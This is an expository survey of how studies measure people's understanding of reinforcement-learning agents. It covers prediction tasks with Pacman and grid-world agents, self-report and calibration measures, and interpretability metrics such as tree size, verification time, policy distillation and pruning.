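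Participants picked up to two of six objects for each of three agents. They earned a point if they picked the object the agent cared about, either alone or with Pacman. Someone guessing at random would average 0.5 points out of 3 by picking one object per agent, or 0.2 by picking two. The control group averaged 0.8, the group with the older images 1.18, and the group with the new images 1.65. The difference between the new-image group and the control group was statistically significant (p = 0.001).

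Two details complicate this result. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who gave nonsensical answers, finished too quickly or never looked at the counterfactual images. The last reason could apply only to the groups with images, and the group with the new images lost seven people while the control group lost none. If the excluded people were less careful in general, removing them biases the comparison in favour of the explanations. The new images also changed the agent's action as intended only 46% to 59% of the time, depending on the agent. People may have learned which objects mattered by seeing which ones changed, even when the altered scene would not have led the agent to take the intended action.

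The same participants then chose which agent should play for them if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. The three groups did not differ significantly on this task. Huber and colleagues suggest that knowing an agent's strategy isn't enough to make this choice, because people must also know which strategies work in Pacman. An aggressive agent that hunts blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, but many people assume that the agent that survives longer will score more. So the second task measured how well people understood the game as well as the agents.

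*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) tested whether people could predict an agent's next action. In the task, an agent moves around a 5×5 grid and has to shoot a dragon, sometimes after chopping down a tree or wall that blocks its shot. The paper's explanation method looks for counterfactual situations that the agent could easily reach from its current position. In the study, 63 people saw explanations from this method and 58 saw explanations from the method in *GANterfactual-RL*. For each of two agents, participants studied ten situations with explanations, then predicted the agent's action in ten others without explanations. Each agent had six possible actions: four moves, shoot and chop.

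The first group predicted 76.19% of actions correctly and the second 70.94% (p = 0.0185). With six options, the chance-corrected scores are 0.71 and 0.65. The better explanations led to about one more correct answer in every 20.

These high scores don't show that either explanation taught people much, because the study had no comparison group without explanations. Anyone who knows the rules can guess that an agent with a clear line to the dragon will shoot. Gajcin and Dusparic changed their procedure for selecting situations because the original one mostly produced situations where the agent should shoot.

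The rest of the study gives another reason for doubt. One agent went round walls to save points, while the other chopped through them to save time. When asked which agent they would choose to save points and which to finish quickly, people who had seen the better explanations were right 53.17% of the time, and the others 58.62%. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.65). It seems that participants could predict the behaviour the agents shared but had not learned how they differed. A prediction test limited to situations with a wall in the way might have produced much lower scores.

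More recent work still uses behaviour prediction. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen a few steps later in a simple war game. All eight answers were correct when players had a diagram of how the numbers of different units affected one another, compared with four of eight when they had a different kind of explanation. Only the players without the diagram could look back at earlier states, so the explanation was not the only difference between the two conditions. The researchers present the result as suggestive because the sample was so small.

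### Information power

The tasks so far depend on a set of test situations that a researcher has chosen. Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2025), in *How informative is your XAI?*, propose listing the rules of a task and counting how many of them people learn while an AI system helps and explains itself. They call the result the system's information power. For user i and system m, it is

IP_i(m) = a_m × Σ γ_j × (rules about feature j that the user learned / all rules about feature j)

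The sum covers every feature of the task. The weights γ_j add up to 1 and can be larger for rules that are harder to discover. a_m is the accuracy of the AI system's advice. The system's overall score is the average over all users and lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a task has four rules about water and two about fuel, water and fuel have equal weight, and the system's advice is 90% accurate. If a user learns three of the water rules and one of the fuel rules, the system scores 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.56.

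Matarese and colleagues built a simulated nuclear power plant for this purpose, because most people know nothing about running one. Users try to produce as much energy as possible without damaging the plant. They have 12 possible actions, such as moving the reactor's rods or adding water to the steam generator. At any point they can ask an AI system what it would do and why. It might answer that it would add water because the level in the steam generator is at or below 25. Afterwards users run the plant without help and take a test, which can include questions about what the system would do in situations they haven't seen.

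Unlike a single accuracy figure, the proposal shows which rules people missed. However, Matarese and colleagues report no results from participants, and the formula has a weakness as a measure of understanding because it multiplies by the accuracy of the advice. A system that is right half the time can't score above 0.5, even if users learn every rule. That makes sense for judging how useful the system is as a teacher, but a developer looking for faults needs to understand a bad system just as well as a good one.

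The formula also credits the system with everything users learn. Matarese and colleagues argue that this is justified because users start with no knowledge of the task. But users also operate the plant themselves, so someone who lets the water run out may learn the rule about water without asking for an explanation. Researchers could correct for this by giving another group the same plant without explanations and subtracting that group's score.

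The method applies in fewer situations than the prediction tasks do. It requires a task with fixed, known rules, a system that can answer "what" and "why" questions, and users who aren't experts. It could be used with the cleaning robot only if someone gave the robot a way to answer questions.

### Making a score interpretable

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that receives no explanations, to check whether people are guessing or biased towards certain answers. They also suggest that this group could receive a plain description of the agent's next action, to test whether people can use it without being told how the agent decides.

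The chess study by Shymanski and colleagues also had a third group that received empty explanations as a control, similar to a light that flashes at random. For one move, the useful explanation was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and the empty one was "This move is the most advantageous", which people already knew because the agent had recommended the move. Scores on the test puzzles differed between the groups that received useful and empty explanations. But the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and the puzzles tested what people had learned about chess tactics. The study supports using empty explanations as a control, but it provides little evidence about whether people understood the agent that chose the moves.

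The unseen situations in a test need to differ from the practice ones in ways that could change what the agent does. If a user has learned that the dragon hunter shoots when the dragon is in the same row, moving both down a row tests almost nothing, but putting a wall between them tests whether the user knows how a wall affects what the agent does.

Even an unfamiliar situation is a poor test if people can guess the answer from common sense. In Gyevnar and Towers's example of goal prediction, the soldier protects the villager, as most people would expect. A participant could choose the right goal without looking at the explanation. Goals that seem irrational, such as dying as soon as possible, are more useful because people have to learn them from the agent. Researchers can also test the questions on a few people who have never seen the agent, and keep the questions those people tend to get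 wrong.

A score applies only to people like those who took the test. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation clear to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in another field, and vice versa. In the 2021 Pacman study, saliency maps made no significant difference across all participants, but among the few with advanced AI experience, those who saw the maps were better at choosing between agents than those who didn't. Each group had only four or five such people, so the pattern could easily be due to chance, but it shows why a study should report what its participants already knew.

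Some researchers save time and money by having a language model, instead of a person, read the explanation and predict another model's behaviour. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the language model can make its predictions without using the explanation, in which case a high score doesn't show whether the explanation would help a human user.

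## Do users know how well they understand an agent?

Asking people how well they understand an agent takes only a few minutes, while testing whether they can predict it takes preparation. Researchers can put the same questions to users of a chess program or a cleaning robot without having to know the right answers. Self-report measures remain common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) used perceived understanding and perceived trust as its main outcomes for 128 participants, and both rose when a language model added explanations to charts about an AI system. These ratings are good evidence of understanding only if people can tell how well they understand.

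### Explanation satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system explained to them. On its Explanation Satisfaction Scale, users rate their agreement with eight statements from 1 to 5. These include statements that the user understands how the system works, that the explanation seems complete, that it has enough detail, and that it lets the user judge when to trust the system.

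Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each of nine draft statements was essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one that many found confusing. It was the only statement where agreement meant a worse rating of the explanation, so someone who tends to agree with everything now gets a high score.

Eight volunteers then rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The researchers had deliberately made some of the explanations sparse or partly wrong. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. (The maximum on the published scale is 40, so the volunteers presumably used a longer version.)

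Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale was valid, but neither check compared people's ratings with what they could do. They warned that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They did not offer the scale as a test of mental models, and recommended separate tasks for that, such as predictions with a confidence rating for each. The later journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023), also treats satisfaction and mental models separately. Yet Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often declare an explanation successful based on good ratings alone.

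Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, compared five statements adapted from the scale with people's predictions. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. The label depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked that stretch correctly for one group, but was shifted for the other three so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the stretch. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the labels of 20 more without feedback.

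People with the correct heatmaps predicted 69% of labels correctly, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. People with the least accurate heatmaps predicted 52.5% correctly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, but 37% of them still agreed. Averaged across the groups, agreement with any one statement had a correlation of at most 0.24 with accuracy. The correlations were higher among people with correct heatmaps, from 0.28 to 0.43, but close to zero among the 28 people in that group who got fewer than 80% of the labels right. This last result is only suggestive, because splitting people by their scores tends to weaken correlations. If it holds, ratings are least informative for people with the poorest understanding.

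### Perceived predictability

People might be better judges of something more specific than satisfaction. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) presents a scale for how well users feel they can predict a system. Users rate six statements from 1 to 7. Two are about whether the user has seen enough of the system ("I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves"), two are about whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern and understandable reasons, and two are about whether the user can predict it overall.

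Schuff and colleagues started with 60 candidate statements, based partly on interviews about what people mean by predicting an AI system. Six experts rated how relevant and clear each one was, which cut the list to 40. Twenty online workers then put the statements into their own words and explained their ratings, so the researchers could find wording that people misread. After this round and another with five people, 12 statements remained. The researchers chose the final six using ratings from 200 more people.

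Those 200 people saw a fictional system that sorted coloured shapes into class A or class B. It came in five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the system was. Ratings differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of versions. The scale was also very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who agree with one statement also tend to agree with the others, was 0.96 in this study and 0.87 in a second. The three pairs of statements were so closely related that Schuff and colleagues consider a single average sufficient for most purposes. A high alpha shows that the statements measure the same thing, but that thing may not be the ability to predict.

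The second study tested that directly with another 200 people, who studied 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. The program made systematic mistakes, such as labelling "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants predicted its labels for new sentences and then filled in the scale. Their ratings had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of labels they predicted correctly.

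Schuff and colleagues also added random noise to the word scores. People's predictions got worse, but their ratings didn't fall significantly. Only 25 people saw each noisy version, so a modest drop could have gone undetected. When the importance of each word was shown as a heatmap instead of a bar chart, ratings rose but predictions didn't improve, although both displays contained the same information. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive, and mistook this for knowledge of the program. People can't do this with arbitrary shapes, which may be why the scale worked better in the first study.

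A more complex analysis did find a link after allowing for curved relationships and holding factors such as trust and explanation format constant. Perceived predictability helped to predict accuracy (p = 0.01), but accuracy did not help to predict perceived predictability (p = 0.14). This asymmetry is hard to interpret because it depends on how the model fitted its curves. A straight-line regression with the same variables would give the same p-value in both directions. In the same analysis, people who trusted the program more made worse predictions.

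### Four Ms. Pacman agents

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could recognise the long-term goals of agents that play Ms. Pacman, and whether people knew when their answers were right.

The researchers trained four agents with different reward functions. The first earned 1 point for each dot it ate, and the second earned 1 point for each power pill and each blue ghost. The third earned half a point for every time step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every time step it survived, so it tried to die quickly. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options.

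There were four kinds of explanation.

- A video showed what the agent had done in a similar situation during training.
- A chart and a written description gave the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 time steps.
- A sentence described the agent's next action.
- A saliency map highlighted the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each kind of explanation, in random order, which produced 1,600 answers. They identified the correct goal 53.0% of the time with the videos, 34.9% with the expected rewards, 28.7% with the next action and 22.5% with the saliency maps. Guessing would give 25%, so the chance-corrected scores are 0.37, 0.13, 0.05 and −0.03.

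The study had no group without explanations, but the plain description of the next action can serve as a baseline, and the videos did 24 percentage points better. They may have worked because they showed the agent playing. The result supports letting people watch well-chosen behaviour, but is weaker evidence about explanations of what happens inside an agent. The videos also worked better for some goals than others. People recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but recognised the dot-eater only 40.5% of the time and mistook it for the hunter slightly more often than that.

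The result for expected rewards depends largely on one goal. People identified the agent whose goal was to die 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Someone who relied only on the minus sign, and guessed among the other three goals when it was absent, would average 50% overall. Participants scored well below that, so many of them seem to have missed this clue.

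The sentence about the next action also did well for only one goal. People correctly identified the agent trying to survive 46.5% of the time, but they chose "survive" for 144 of the 400 questions, though it was the correct answer for only 100. Towers and colleagues suspect people preferred to believe the agent was trying to stay alive. A preference like this raises accuracy for the favoured goal and lowers it for others.

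With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People most often took the dot-eater for the hunter, the hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the hunter, and the agent whose goal was to die for the dot-eater. A saliency map shows which parts of the input influenced the agent's decision, but not the agent's goal. If it highlights a ghost, the agent could be chasing the ghost, avoiding it or trying to be caught. Viewers have to infer the goal themselves, and Towers and colleagues argue that they make the same mistakes when the features they associate with a goal differ from the ones the network uses. The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because with random guessing the most common answer would also be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time. The agent whose goal was to die is the clearest case, since 37 of 100 answers called it the dot-eater.

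### Confidence in the wrong answers

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-level scale. After each set of four questions, they also rated from 1 to 5 how easy the goal was to identify and how well the explanation helped them understand it. The table groups the two highest confidence levels together and the two lowest together, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Explanation | Correct when unconfident | Correct when neutral | Correct when confident | Ease | Understanding |
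|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 38% (37) | 49% (92) | 57% (271) | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 35% (88) | 33% (132) | 37% (180) | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 33% (51) | 29% (129) | 28% (220) | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 18% (97) | 25% (115) | 24% (188) | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers, but only 38% of those confident answers were right. Towers and colleagues conclude that users were often highly overconfident. "Confident" doesn't correspond to a particular probability, so we don't know how overconfident they were. But confident answers based on saliency maps or the next action were right about as often as guesses, so people had little basis for their confidence, however they understood the word.

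Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the videos. In answers about the next action, the two seem to have been unrelated. People got 5 of 9 "very unconfident" answers right and only 10 of 48 "very confident" ones, but accuracy at the three levels in between was almost constant, at 29% to 30%. The apparent tendency for more confident answers to be less accurate therefore rests on few answers.

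Ratings of whole explanations could also have misled a designer. People rated the next action almost as helpful as the videos for understanding the agent's goal, but they were right far less often when they saw the next action. They rated expected rewards lowest, even though that explanation led to the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's ratings of ease or understanding and their accuracy. With only four questions per explanation, though, each person's accuracy depended heavily on luck, which would hide a moderate correlation. People who spent longer on the questions, as measured by a hidden timer, tended to do better (a correlation of 0.33), while average confidence was only very weakly related to accuracy.

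The experiment covered one game and four agents, and half of the participants finished within about 14 minutes. They judged still images or short clips, and some said they found the explanations or the task confusing. The survey had no attention checks after the introduction, so careless answers may have weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. People who worked with an agent for weeks would see some of their predictions fail and might become less confident. They might also keep their mistaken beliefs, as the care-centre staff did with their patrol robot.

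### Why people misjudge their understanding

People tend to think they understand how something works in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth." *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research that applies this idea to AI and argues that a simplified explanation of one decision can make users overestimate their understanding of the whole model. For example, people may think they understand an agent because they understand the sentence "the agent will move left."

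Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered correctly 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's prediction. When they also saw an explanation, they answered correctly 48.8% of the time but were more confident. The experiment did not measure how well people understood the AI.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners who use AI agents, 73.0% of survey respondents said they fully understood how their agents behaved, while almost half of those interviewed described partial or no understanding. Hoffman and colleagues note that asking people to explain a system can correct their overestimates of how well they understand it, which may partly account for the gap. The survey and interviews used different samples, so differences between the two groups may also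 have contributed.

People can sometimes judge their own understanding with some accuracy. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that programmers who said they understood their code better tended to answer more questions about it correctly. Those who worked with a coding agent understood their code less well than those who used a chatbot, and generally rated their understanding lower too. However, they were rating their understanding of code they had just helped to produce, not of the agent that wrote it.

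People may also judge their own understanding better when they can test their ideas about the agent. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets users search for particular kinds of behaviour. Six of its eight users changed their confidence as the evidence justified, for example by becoming less confident when the agent did something that contradicted their theory. One became more confident in a partly correct answer because of confirmation bias. Four of five people who watched a fixed selection of videos also adjusted their confidence appropriately, but theirs fell because the videos didn't help them check their ideas. These groups are too small to show that searching helps people judge their own understanding.

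### What self-reports can add

Gyevnar and Towers favour objective tests but still recommend asking people for their opinions, because these may help researchers study whether people will adopt an explanation. An explanation that improves predictions is of little use if people find it tedious and switch it off. Hoffman and colleagues go further and suggest that the most direct test of a system may be how easily prospective users can be persuaded to adopt it. They also observe that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations.

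Schuff and colleagues draw a comparison with a 2019 teaching study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students learned more in classes with active exercises than in lectures but felt they had learned less. Test scores alone would have shown that the exercises worked, but not the feeling that might lead students to avoid them. The chart of expected rewards in Ms. Pacman could have a similar problem if people would do better with it after practice but dislike it too much to try.

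Users' opinions of explanations may predict which ones they will use. This is a good reason to collect opinions, but not to treat them as a measure of understanding. None of these experiments tracked which explanations people went on to use, so the link between ratings and use is still an assumption here. If ratings do predict use, poor explanations with high ratings are a greater concern, because people will use them.

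Ratings alone are enough when researchers only want to know which explanation people prefer. Researchers need both kinds of measure when people will choose whether to use an explanation, or when their confidence affects what they do. A supervisor who is wrongly sure that a robot will avoid a vase won't reach for the stop button, while one who knows they can't predict the robot will watch it more closely.

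### Measuring calibration

People are well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy. To measure this, researchers can ask for the probability that each answer is right. If a person is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, about 70% of those answers should be correct. The simplest summary is

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

For example, someone with an average confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 40% is overconfident by 30 percentage points. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a viewer of the cleaning robot answers 20 questions. They are 90% confident in ten answers and get five right, and 30% confident in the other ten and get seven right. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 60%, so their overconfidence is zero, even though their confidence is badly misleading. Researchers can detect this by grouping answers by confidence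 and averaging the size of the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

Here n_k is the number of answers in group k and N is the total number of answers. For this viewer, the error is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

Good calibration doesn't imply understanding. A person who guesses every answer in a four-option test and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated, on average, but knows nothing about the agent. A study should therefore report accuracy alongside calibration. It should also give the number of answers at each level of confidence, as Towers and colleagues did, so that readers can see when a striking percentage comes from only nine answers. Studies should report results separately for each explanation, because combining them could hide that confidence was informative for the videos but not for the saliency maps.

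Researchers can also give people a reason to report their confidence honestly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) asked members of the public to judge an AI that classified skin lesions, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates of the quality of its predictions. Participants gained nothing by simply expressing more or less trust. A similar bonus could reward users for accurately estimating how well they understand an agent.

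People's ratings of their own understanding before and after an explanation can be hard to compare, because the explanation may change their standards. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding the same before and after seeing explanations of an AI system, but said in conversation that it had improved. The explanations had shown them how much more there was to know, so they had raised their standard for a "good understanding". The paper recommends also asking people how much information they feel they have about the system. Confidence in specific predictions is less vulnerable to this problem, because researchers can check each prediction against what the agent does.

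## What do measures based on an agent's architecture count?

Testing whether people can predict an agent takes participants, money and time. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that even simple experiments with people need approvals, and that meeting all these requirements may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. A computer can count the parts of a policy in a moment, and anyone who repeats the count gets the same number. Counting also makes large comparisons practical. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared about 40,000 policies. Testing each policy with 30 different people would take 1.2 million participants.

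### Nodes, parameters, depth and verification time

Many of these counts come from work on decision trees. Each decision node compares an input with a threshold ("is the car's speed above 0.02?"), and each leaf gives an action. Every count is based on an assumption about the person who will read the policy.

| Count | What it measures | What it assumes about the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes or leaves | The size of the whole tree | Reads all of it and finds every node equally hard |
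| Parameters | How many numbers the policy stores | Finds every number equally hard to take in |
| Depth | The longest path from the top of the tree to a leaf | Follows one decision at a time |
| Verification time | How long a computer needs to prove something about the policy | Struggles with the same policies as the computer |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) justifies measuring depth on the grounds that a depth limit bounds the longest path an auditor has to trace. But depth is a poor guide to how much there is to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) turned the neural networks that steer a simulated team of drones into trees. A full tree of depth 15 has 32,767 decision nodes, but theirs had about 1,800 per drone. At depth 20, theirs had about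 4,200, while a full tree would have over a million. They verify the whole trees by computer and suggest that people audit only extracts of 8 to 15 nodes on the paths that lead towards collisions.

Formal verification means proving that a policy has some property in every situation within a stated range, instead of testing a sample. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) used it to find how far a state in the Atari game Pong could change before an agent chose a different action. Verification took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states when the agent was a decision tree with 769 nodes. For a neural network, it took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and ran out of time on the fifth after an hour. The tree was much easier for a computer to verify, but few people would want to read all 769 nodes.

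Verification time also depends on the agent's surroundings. Farooq and Iqbal needed 52 minutes to verify a team of five drones and almost four hours to verify a team of seven, although the trees had a depth limit of 15 in both cases. Adding two drones to the team would not make one drone's tree take a person four times as long to understand.

A more theoretical approach ranks types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied three questions. What is the smallest change to the input that would change the output? What is the smallest set of input features that determines the output, whatever values the other features take? If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a positive output?

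Under standard assumptions, all three questions are harder for neural networks than for a class of models that includes decision trees. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier for linear models than for trees, but counting the ways to fill in unknown features is easier for trees. So even when the "reader" is a computer, which model is more interpretable depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one for people.

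### Distilling a policy and unfolding it

Counting nodes works for comparing two trees, but not for comparing a tree with a neural network. Kohler and colleagues wanted a measure that would work for both trees and neural networks, and their method has four steps.

1. Take a neural network that has learned the task well. This is the expert.
2. Distil it, which means training a simpler policy to imitate the expert's actions. The simpler policy may be a linear formula, a decision tree or a small neural network.
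3. Unfold the simpler policy by rewriting it as a plain sequence of arithmetic operations and comparisons.
4. Measure how long the unfolded program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies.

A student trained to imitate an expert using only the expert's own runs has no examples of what to do after a mistake the expert never made. A common remedy is to let the student act, record what the expert would have done in each state the student reached, and retrain the student with those examples added. Bastani and colleagues also gave more weight to states where a wrong action would lower the score more. With this weighting, a tree of 769 nodes played Pong perfectly, while the smallest perfect tree they found without it had 7,967 nodes. Since the task and the score were the same, a large part of a tree's size can come from the training method.

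Unfolding addresses a problem with timing policies. Programs usually run a neural network through a software library that multiplies whole grids of numbers at once, while a person would have to do each multiplication separately. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used decision speed as a proxy for interpretability but ran the networks through their usual library, PyTorch, so its timings reflected the software as well as the policies.

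Kohler and colleagues found that unfolding policies changes their ranking. Before unfolding, policies of the same type got similar scores even when one had far more parameters than another, because the fixed overhead of a library call can easily exceed the time taken by a few dozen extra multiplications. After unfolding, every operation adds to the program's running time and length, so larger policies score worse.

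### Counting the operations in one policy

One of the policies in the paper is a linear policy for MountainCar, a game in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The inputs are the car's position x and velocity v, and the three actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. The policy gives each action a score:

score = (weight₁ × x) + (weight₂ × v) + constant

Each score takes two multiplications and two additions or subtractions, so three scores take 12 operations. Finding the highest score takes two comparisons, for a total of 14 operations per decision.

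A full tree of depth 3 makes three comparisons per decision and has seven decision nodes, while one of depth 10 makes ten comparisons and has 1,023 decision nodes. The table also includes an invented neural network with four hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The network then calculates the three scores from the four results.

| Policy | Operations for one decision | Operations in the whole program |
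|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Full tree, depth 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Linear policy | 14 | 14 |
| Small neural network | 46 | 46 |

The deeper tree beats the linear policy in the first column but comes last in the second. A user can find out why the car just pushed left by following ten comparisons, but may have to check all 1,023 to find out whether it ever pushes left at high speed. The first column corresponds to time per decision and the second to program size, much like Lipton's two versions of simulatability.

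Both columns give every operation the same weight. A processor multiplies two numbers about as easily as it compares them, but a person can see at a glance that 0.31 is less than 0.5 and would need paper to multiply −0.52 by 1.37. The count also depends on how the programmer writes the policy. Subtracting the "push left" formula from all three sets one score permanently to zero but never changes which score is highest, so the car behaves exactly as before. The policy then needs 10 operations instead of 14: four multiplications, four additions or subtractions and two comparisons.

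### Size and performance

Kohler and colleagues compared 15 classes of policy on tasks that included landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari games Pong and Seaquest. They measured interpretability by a policy's speed and size. No class offered the best trade-off between interpretability and performance on every task, and some policies that scored better on interpretability also performed better. Small policies can therefore perform well, and a task may not need a large network, but a designer would have to try several types of small policy to find out which works.

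In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) found similarly mixed results when they distilled networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. In one version of the landing task, the tree earned an average reward of 233, while the network it copied earned 149. They suggest that the network had overfitted, meaning it had learned details of its training runs that didn't help elsewhere. On HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged animal has to run, the tree earned 5,023 and the network 8,898.

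Unfolding also has limits, including one that Kohler and colleagues identify, programs with loops. A person can immediately understand "keep turning until the path is clear", but the instruction has no fixed length when written out as a plain sequence, because the number of turns isn't known in advance.

### Pruning a tree

A tree that imitates a network often has many more branches than it needs. Ringer and Tokic cut branches while checking that the agent still performed well, and used the number of leaves as their measure of interpretability. They compared three methods. One limits the tree's depth, and another stops splitting once nearly all the examples at a node call for the same action. Their own method, which did best in most environments, removes the nodes the agent visits least often.

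The pruning algorithm runs the policy, counts the visits to each node and removes a batch of the least-visited ones. If the smaller tree earns too little reward, the algorithm splits the batch in half and tries removing each half separately, until it has found the nodes it can't remove without losing too much reward. After each removal it also merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which makes the tree smaller without changing what the agent does.

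The acceptance test sets a minimum reward for each new tree:

minimum = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), Γ)

R_previous is the reward of the last accepted tree. Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is the reward floor, and Γ is the original tree's reward minus Δ. Suppose the original tree earns 200, Δ is 5% of that (10 points), and Φ is 70% (140 points). The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns 192, the next must earn at least 182. If a tree earns 250 by luck, the next needs only 190, because Γ caps the requirement. Repeated small losses can lower the reward to 140 but no further.

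The pseudocode in the paper's appendix instead takes the lower of the floor and the one-step limit, so a tree that earned 145 could be followed by one that earned 135, and the reward could keep falling.

These are some of the steps in the continuous version of the landing task, where the agent controls how hard the engines fire.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
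| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 121 | 136.8 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves is 97% smaller than the original and keeps 87% of its reward. Oddly, the reward dipped at 121 leaves, then mostly recovered when another 89 were removed. Rewards varied by 91 to 158 points around each average, so part of the dip and recovery may be chance. Anyone who picks the 32-leaf tree because it scored well should test it again on new runs. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the last step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance.

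Ringer and Tokic argue that the record of accepted cuts is itself useful, because it shows which branches were removed and how each cut affected the reward. They also acknowledge that leaf count may not reflect how readable a tree is, since a larger tree could be easier to read if its inputs are clearer. They leave user studies to future work.

### Whether the inputs mean anything

How much a reader learns from a tree can depend on its inputs. *ReShap* (2026) presents trees distilled from agents for the landing task and for Atari games, all cut to a depth of three for display. The landing trees split on position, velocity, angle and whether a leg is touching the ground. The Atari trees split on 16 features, named F1 to F16, that a neural network extracted from the screen. A reader can follow "if F7 is above 0.4, go left" without learning anything about the game, yet both kinds of tree could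 have the same depth and number of nodes. The performance tests also used the full trees, so the depth and node counts of the tested trees would not describe the ones shown in the paper.

Lipton calls a model "decomposable" if each of its parts has an intuitive explanation, so a model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs does not qualify. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes a model's interpretability from that of its variables, since a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the person who has to act on it.

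Engineered inputs can make a policy easier to read, but the count leaves out the work of computing them. Farooq and Iqbal replaced 14 raw measurements with 50 designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. At the same depth, the tree then agreed with the network on 97.9% of decisions, up from 78.2%. A node that tests the distance to the nearest target counts as one comparison, but finding the nearest of three targets takes six subtractions, six squarings, three additions and two comparisons. Leaving out those 17 operations may be reasonable, because people can often judge the nearest target by looking at a map. It is less reasonable to leave out the calculation of another feature, the "entropy" of the drone's last five moves, which few people could estimate by eye.

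### What the reader already knows

A node count is the same for every reader, but Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that people take in explanations in "cognitive chunks" whose size depends on expertise. A doctor may treat a group of related diagnoses as one idea where a layperson sees five. Experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

Bashir and Bowling (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use language models in place of human readers. One model explains a program in words, a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation, and the score is how similarly the original and the copy behave. In tests on programs that play a real-time strategy game, deliberately obscured versions scored lower than the originals. This measure can reflect things that a count misses, such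 as variable names. However, the second model may fill gaps in a poor explanation with information about such games from its training data.

### Behaviour over many steps

All these counts describe either how an agent makes one decision or the program that makes all its decisions. Hirota, Sane and Paleja (*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees*, 2026) point out that people think in plans, while a tree usually gives only the next action. They trained trees that also display the agent's next ten actions. In a windy version of the landing task, this raised the average number of parameters from about 75 to between 440 and 506, depending on the training method. By that count, the agent became far less interpretable, even though its user could now see a plan.

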